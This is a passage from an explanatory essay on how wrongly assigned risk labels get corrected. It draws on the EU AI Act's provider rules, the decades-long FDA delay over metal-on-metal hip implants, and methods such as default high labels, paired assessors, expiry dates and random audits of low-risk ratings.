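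The AI Office is also short of staff. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises New York Times reporting that staffing and budget constraints have hampered enforcement and that the office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people. That unit will probably spend little time on hiring software, so its size is only a rough guide to how many labels the office can check.

Even a well-staffed authority can do little about a wrong label on a product that goes on sale before the high-risk duties apply, unless the product's design later changes significantly.

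### When a customer changes the product

A label can be right on the day of sale and wrong a month later because a customer uses the product differently. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which another company can take over the provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, unless a contract allocates the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
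- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

If an employer buys the exempt CV database and connects it to a language model that ranks applicants, the employer has changed the product's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The database's maker is no longer the provider of that version, but it normally still has to help the employer comply, for instance by explaining the known ways the product can fail. Since the 2026 amendments, a maker that refuses this help can be fined up to the same €15 million or 3%.

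This makes sense because the employer knows what it has changed. But the employer has to realise that it has become a provider. Someone in the personnel department who writes a prompt to rank job applications is unlikely to think of the company as a software maker. Article 25 doesn't require the software to alert anyone when its purpose changes, and the original maker may never find out.

"Substantial modification" is also a poor trigger for correcting a low label. The Act defines it partly by whether the provider foresaw the change in its initial conformity assessment, but an exempt product never had such an assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that AI systems change frequently. When the paper appeared in June, the Commission was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification and the division of responsibilities.

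### Twenty-nine years for a hip implant

Nobody can measure how quickly Article 80 corrects labels until the high-risk duties apply. Risk labels for medical devices have a longer history, and one American case shows how slow correction can be even when the regulator has chosen the right label.

In a metal-on-metal hip replacement, a metal ball moves inside a metal socket. The surfaces can shed particles of cobalt and chromium, which may damage the muscle and bone around the joint. Some patients then need a second operation to replace the implant.

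In 1987 the FDA put these hips in class III, its highest risk class. A class III device normally needs full approval, which requires evidence, usually from clinical trials, that it is reasonably safe and effective. But the 1976 device law made an exception for types of device already on sale. Until the FDA specifically required full approval for these hips, makers could use the lighter review normally used for class II devices and show that a new hip was substantially equivalent to an older one.

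Congress told the FDA in 1990 to deal with these leftover device types. In January 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA still hadn't finished and urged it to act quickly.

By then DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, had been selling its ASR XL hip in the US for more than three years, having used the lighter route without needing a clinical trial. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the chain of comparisons behind an ASR hip through 95 devices and more than five decades. Each new device had to resemble an earlier one, so small differences could add up to a design that nobody had tested in patients.

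In 2007, Australia's joint replacement registry, which records first and repeat operations, reported unusually high failure rates for DePuy's ASR hips. DePuy withdrew them from Australia in 2009 and recalled them worldwide in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000. Data from England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed a second operation within five years. The FDA proposed requiring full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements in January 2013 and issued the final order in February 2016, giving makers until May of that year to apply.

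| From | To | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Australian warning, 2007 | Worldwide recall, 2010 | 3 years |
| US sales begin, 2005 | Worldwide recall, 2010 | 5 years |
| Worldwide recall, 2010 | Full approval required, 2016 | 6 years |
| Class III label, 1987 | Full approval required, 2016 | 29 years |

The recall protected future patients long before the FDA's order did. By 2016 surgeons had largely stopped using metal-on-metal hips, so the new requirement prevented few implants. An earlier requirement might not have stopped the ASR, because a two-year trial can miss failures that appear in the fifth year. But the requirement would at least have made DePuy test the hip in patients before selling it widely.

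A software company can correct its product much faster than a surgeon can replace a hip, and may be able to send every customer an update the same day someone finds a mistake. But the update won't give a rejected applicant the job, and someone has to find the mistake first. Australia found the problem with hip replacements because its registry tracked them whatever their risk class. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents doesn't cover products labelled low-risk.

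### Designs that expect mistakes

A company or regulator can plan for wrong labels by giving everything a high label until someone justifies a lower one. The FDA does this for new kinds of devices, and the Model Context Protocol does it for tools without annotations.

A high default label can be clumsy. Until 2012, the maker of a new, low-risk device in the US had to apply through the ordinary route and be turned down before it could ask for a lower class. The default can also be too easy to overturn, as with the presumption that some US federal uses of AI are high-impact. The hip implants show that a high label achieves little if the safeguards don't come with it. The retailer should therefore make it impossible to run an unrated tool without approval, whatever is entered in the spreadsheet.

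Another design uses two assessors who don't see each other's answers. Suppose 10 of the retailer's 100 tools are critical, and one assessor misses two of them and wrongly gives nine of the other 90 a high label. If a second assessor has the same error rates, the two make mistakes independently, and each tool gets the higher of its two labels, the expected number of missed tools falls from 2 to 0.4. The expected number of needless high labels rises from 9 to about 17.

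Real assessors often make the same mistakes, though. In the Nordic round-robin test, most assessors rated the two worst hazards too low. For either hazard, two assessors picked at random would both have rated it too low nearly four times in five. A second assessor helps most if they have different information, as the person who restores the backups would.

Swedish radiologists have tested a version of this design. Normally, two of them read every breast screening image. In the MASAI trial of some 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) had software score the images of about half, and generally only the highest-scoring images went to two readers. Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the ordinary group, and did 44% less reading for the AI group. They could also see what the software had marked, so the labels alone don't explain the result.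 One radiologist still read each low-scoring image, which made a wrong label less dangerous.

A sensitivity test is cheaper than a second assessor. The team varies each doubtful figure and records the value at which the label would change. In the example of the overfilling tank, the label would read "SIL 1, as long as someone is nearby less than 20% of the time". A manager who changes the shifts can then see that the label needs to be checked again. Few teams seem to do this, judging by the British fuel depots.

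Labels can also have expiry dates. US workplace safety rules require many chemical plants to update their hazard analyses at least every five years, although there is little evidence on how many wrong labels those updates correct. Expiry dates create work for assessors, and the EU had to extend its deadlines for medical devices when assessors couldn't keep up.

The consequence of missing the date matters. While the FDA was slow to deal with the hips, makers could keep selling them by the lighter route, so the delay did them no harm. If the retailer's low ratings instead lapsed to "needs approval" after six months, the refunds manager would have a good reason to get them reviewed on time.

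The retailer should review a rating before it expires if the agent gets a new tool or wider permissions, and after any incident. Its permission system could start that review automatically. Boeing reviewed its rating after making MCAS more powerful, but kept it partly because it kept the same assumptions about pilots. The reviewer should therefore have to check the old assumptions against new evidence before confirming a rating.

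### Auditing the low labels

People have reasons to challenge a high label, because it costs them time and money. Low labels get less attention, so someone should pick some at random and assess them again. If a share w of the low labels is wrong, and the auditor recognises every wrong one, the chance that a sample of 30 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − w)^30

The formula assumes many more than 30 low labels to choose from. The table also shows results for auditors who are less likely to recognize a wrong label. The last column roughly matches New York City's performance when it checked employers under its hiring law.

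| Low labels that are wrong | Auditor recognises all of them | Recognises half | Recognises one in 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 79% | 16% |
| 1% | 26% | 14% | 2% |

A sample of 30 will therefore usually reveal a labelling process that is often wrong, but it can easily miss rare mistakes. If the retailer checks 30 labels and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 10%. It would need to check 299 labels to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 1% of labels are wrong.

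*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which the Danish tax authorities thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. People had hidden almost none of the income that employers and banks also reported, but a substantial share of the income that nobody else reported. Those who had been audited, or who received a letter threatening an audit, reported more of that income the next year. A provider labelling its own product is in a similar position to a taxpayer whose income nobody else reports, so random audits might improve even the labels that the auditor never checks. The analogy is imperfect, because taxpayers usually know their income better than a provider knows whether an exception applies.

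An auditor can find more mistakes by checking the tools most likely to be mislabeled. Suppose a company has labeled 1,000 tools as low-criticality and ten of those labels are wrong, eight of them on the 100 tools that can delete data or send money. A random sample of 30 tools from the whole list has about a 26% chance of including at least one wrong label, compared with about 95% for a random sample of 30 from those 100 tools.

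The choice also affects whether the auditor finds a wrong label before it causes a loss. Suppose one of the eight mislabelled tools would cause a serious loss once every two years on average, and the company audits 30 tools a month. If it draws them from the whole list, the loss will come before the audit nearly 60% of the time. If it draws them from the 100 dangerous tools, that falls to about 12%. But then nobody would check the other two wrong labels, so the company should use a few of its monthly audits on tools that look harmless.
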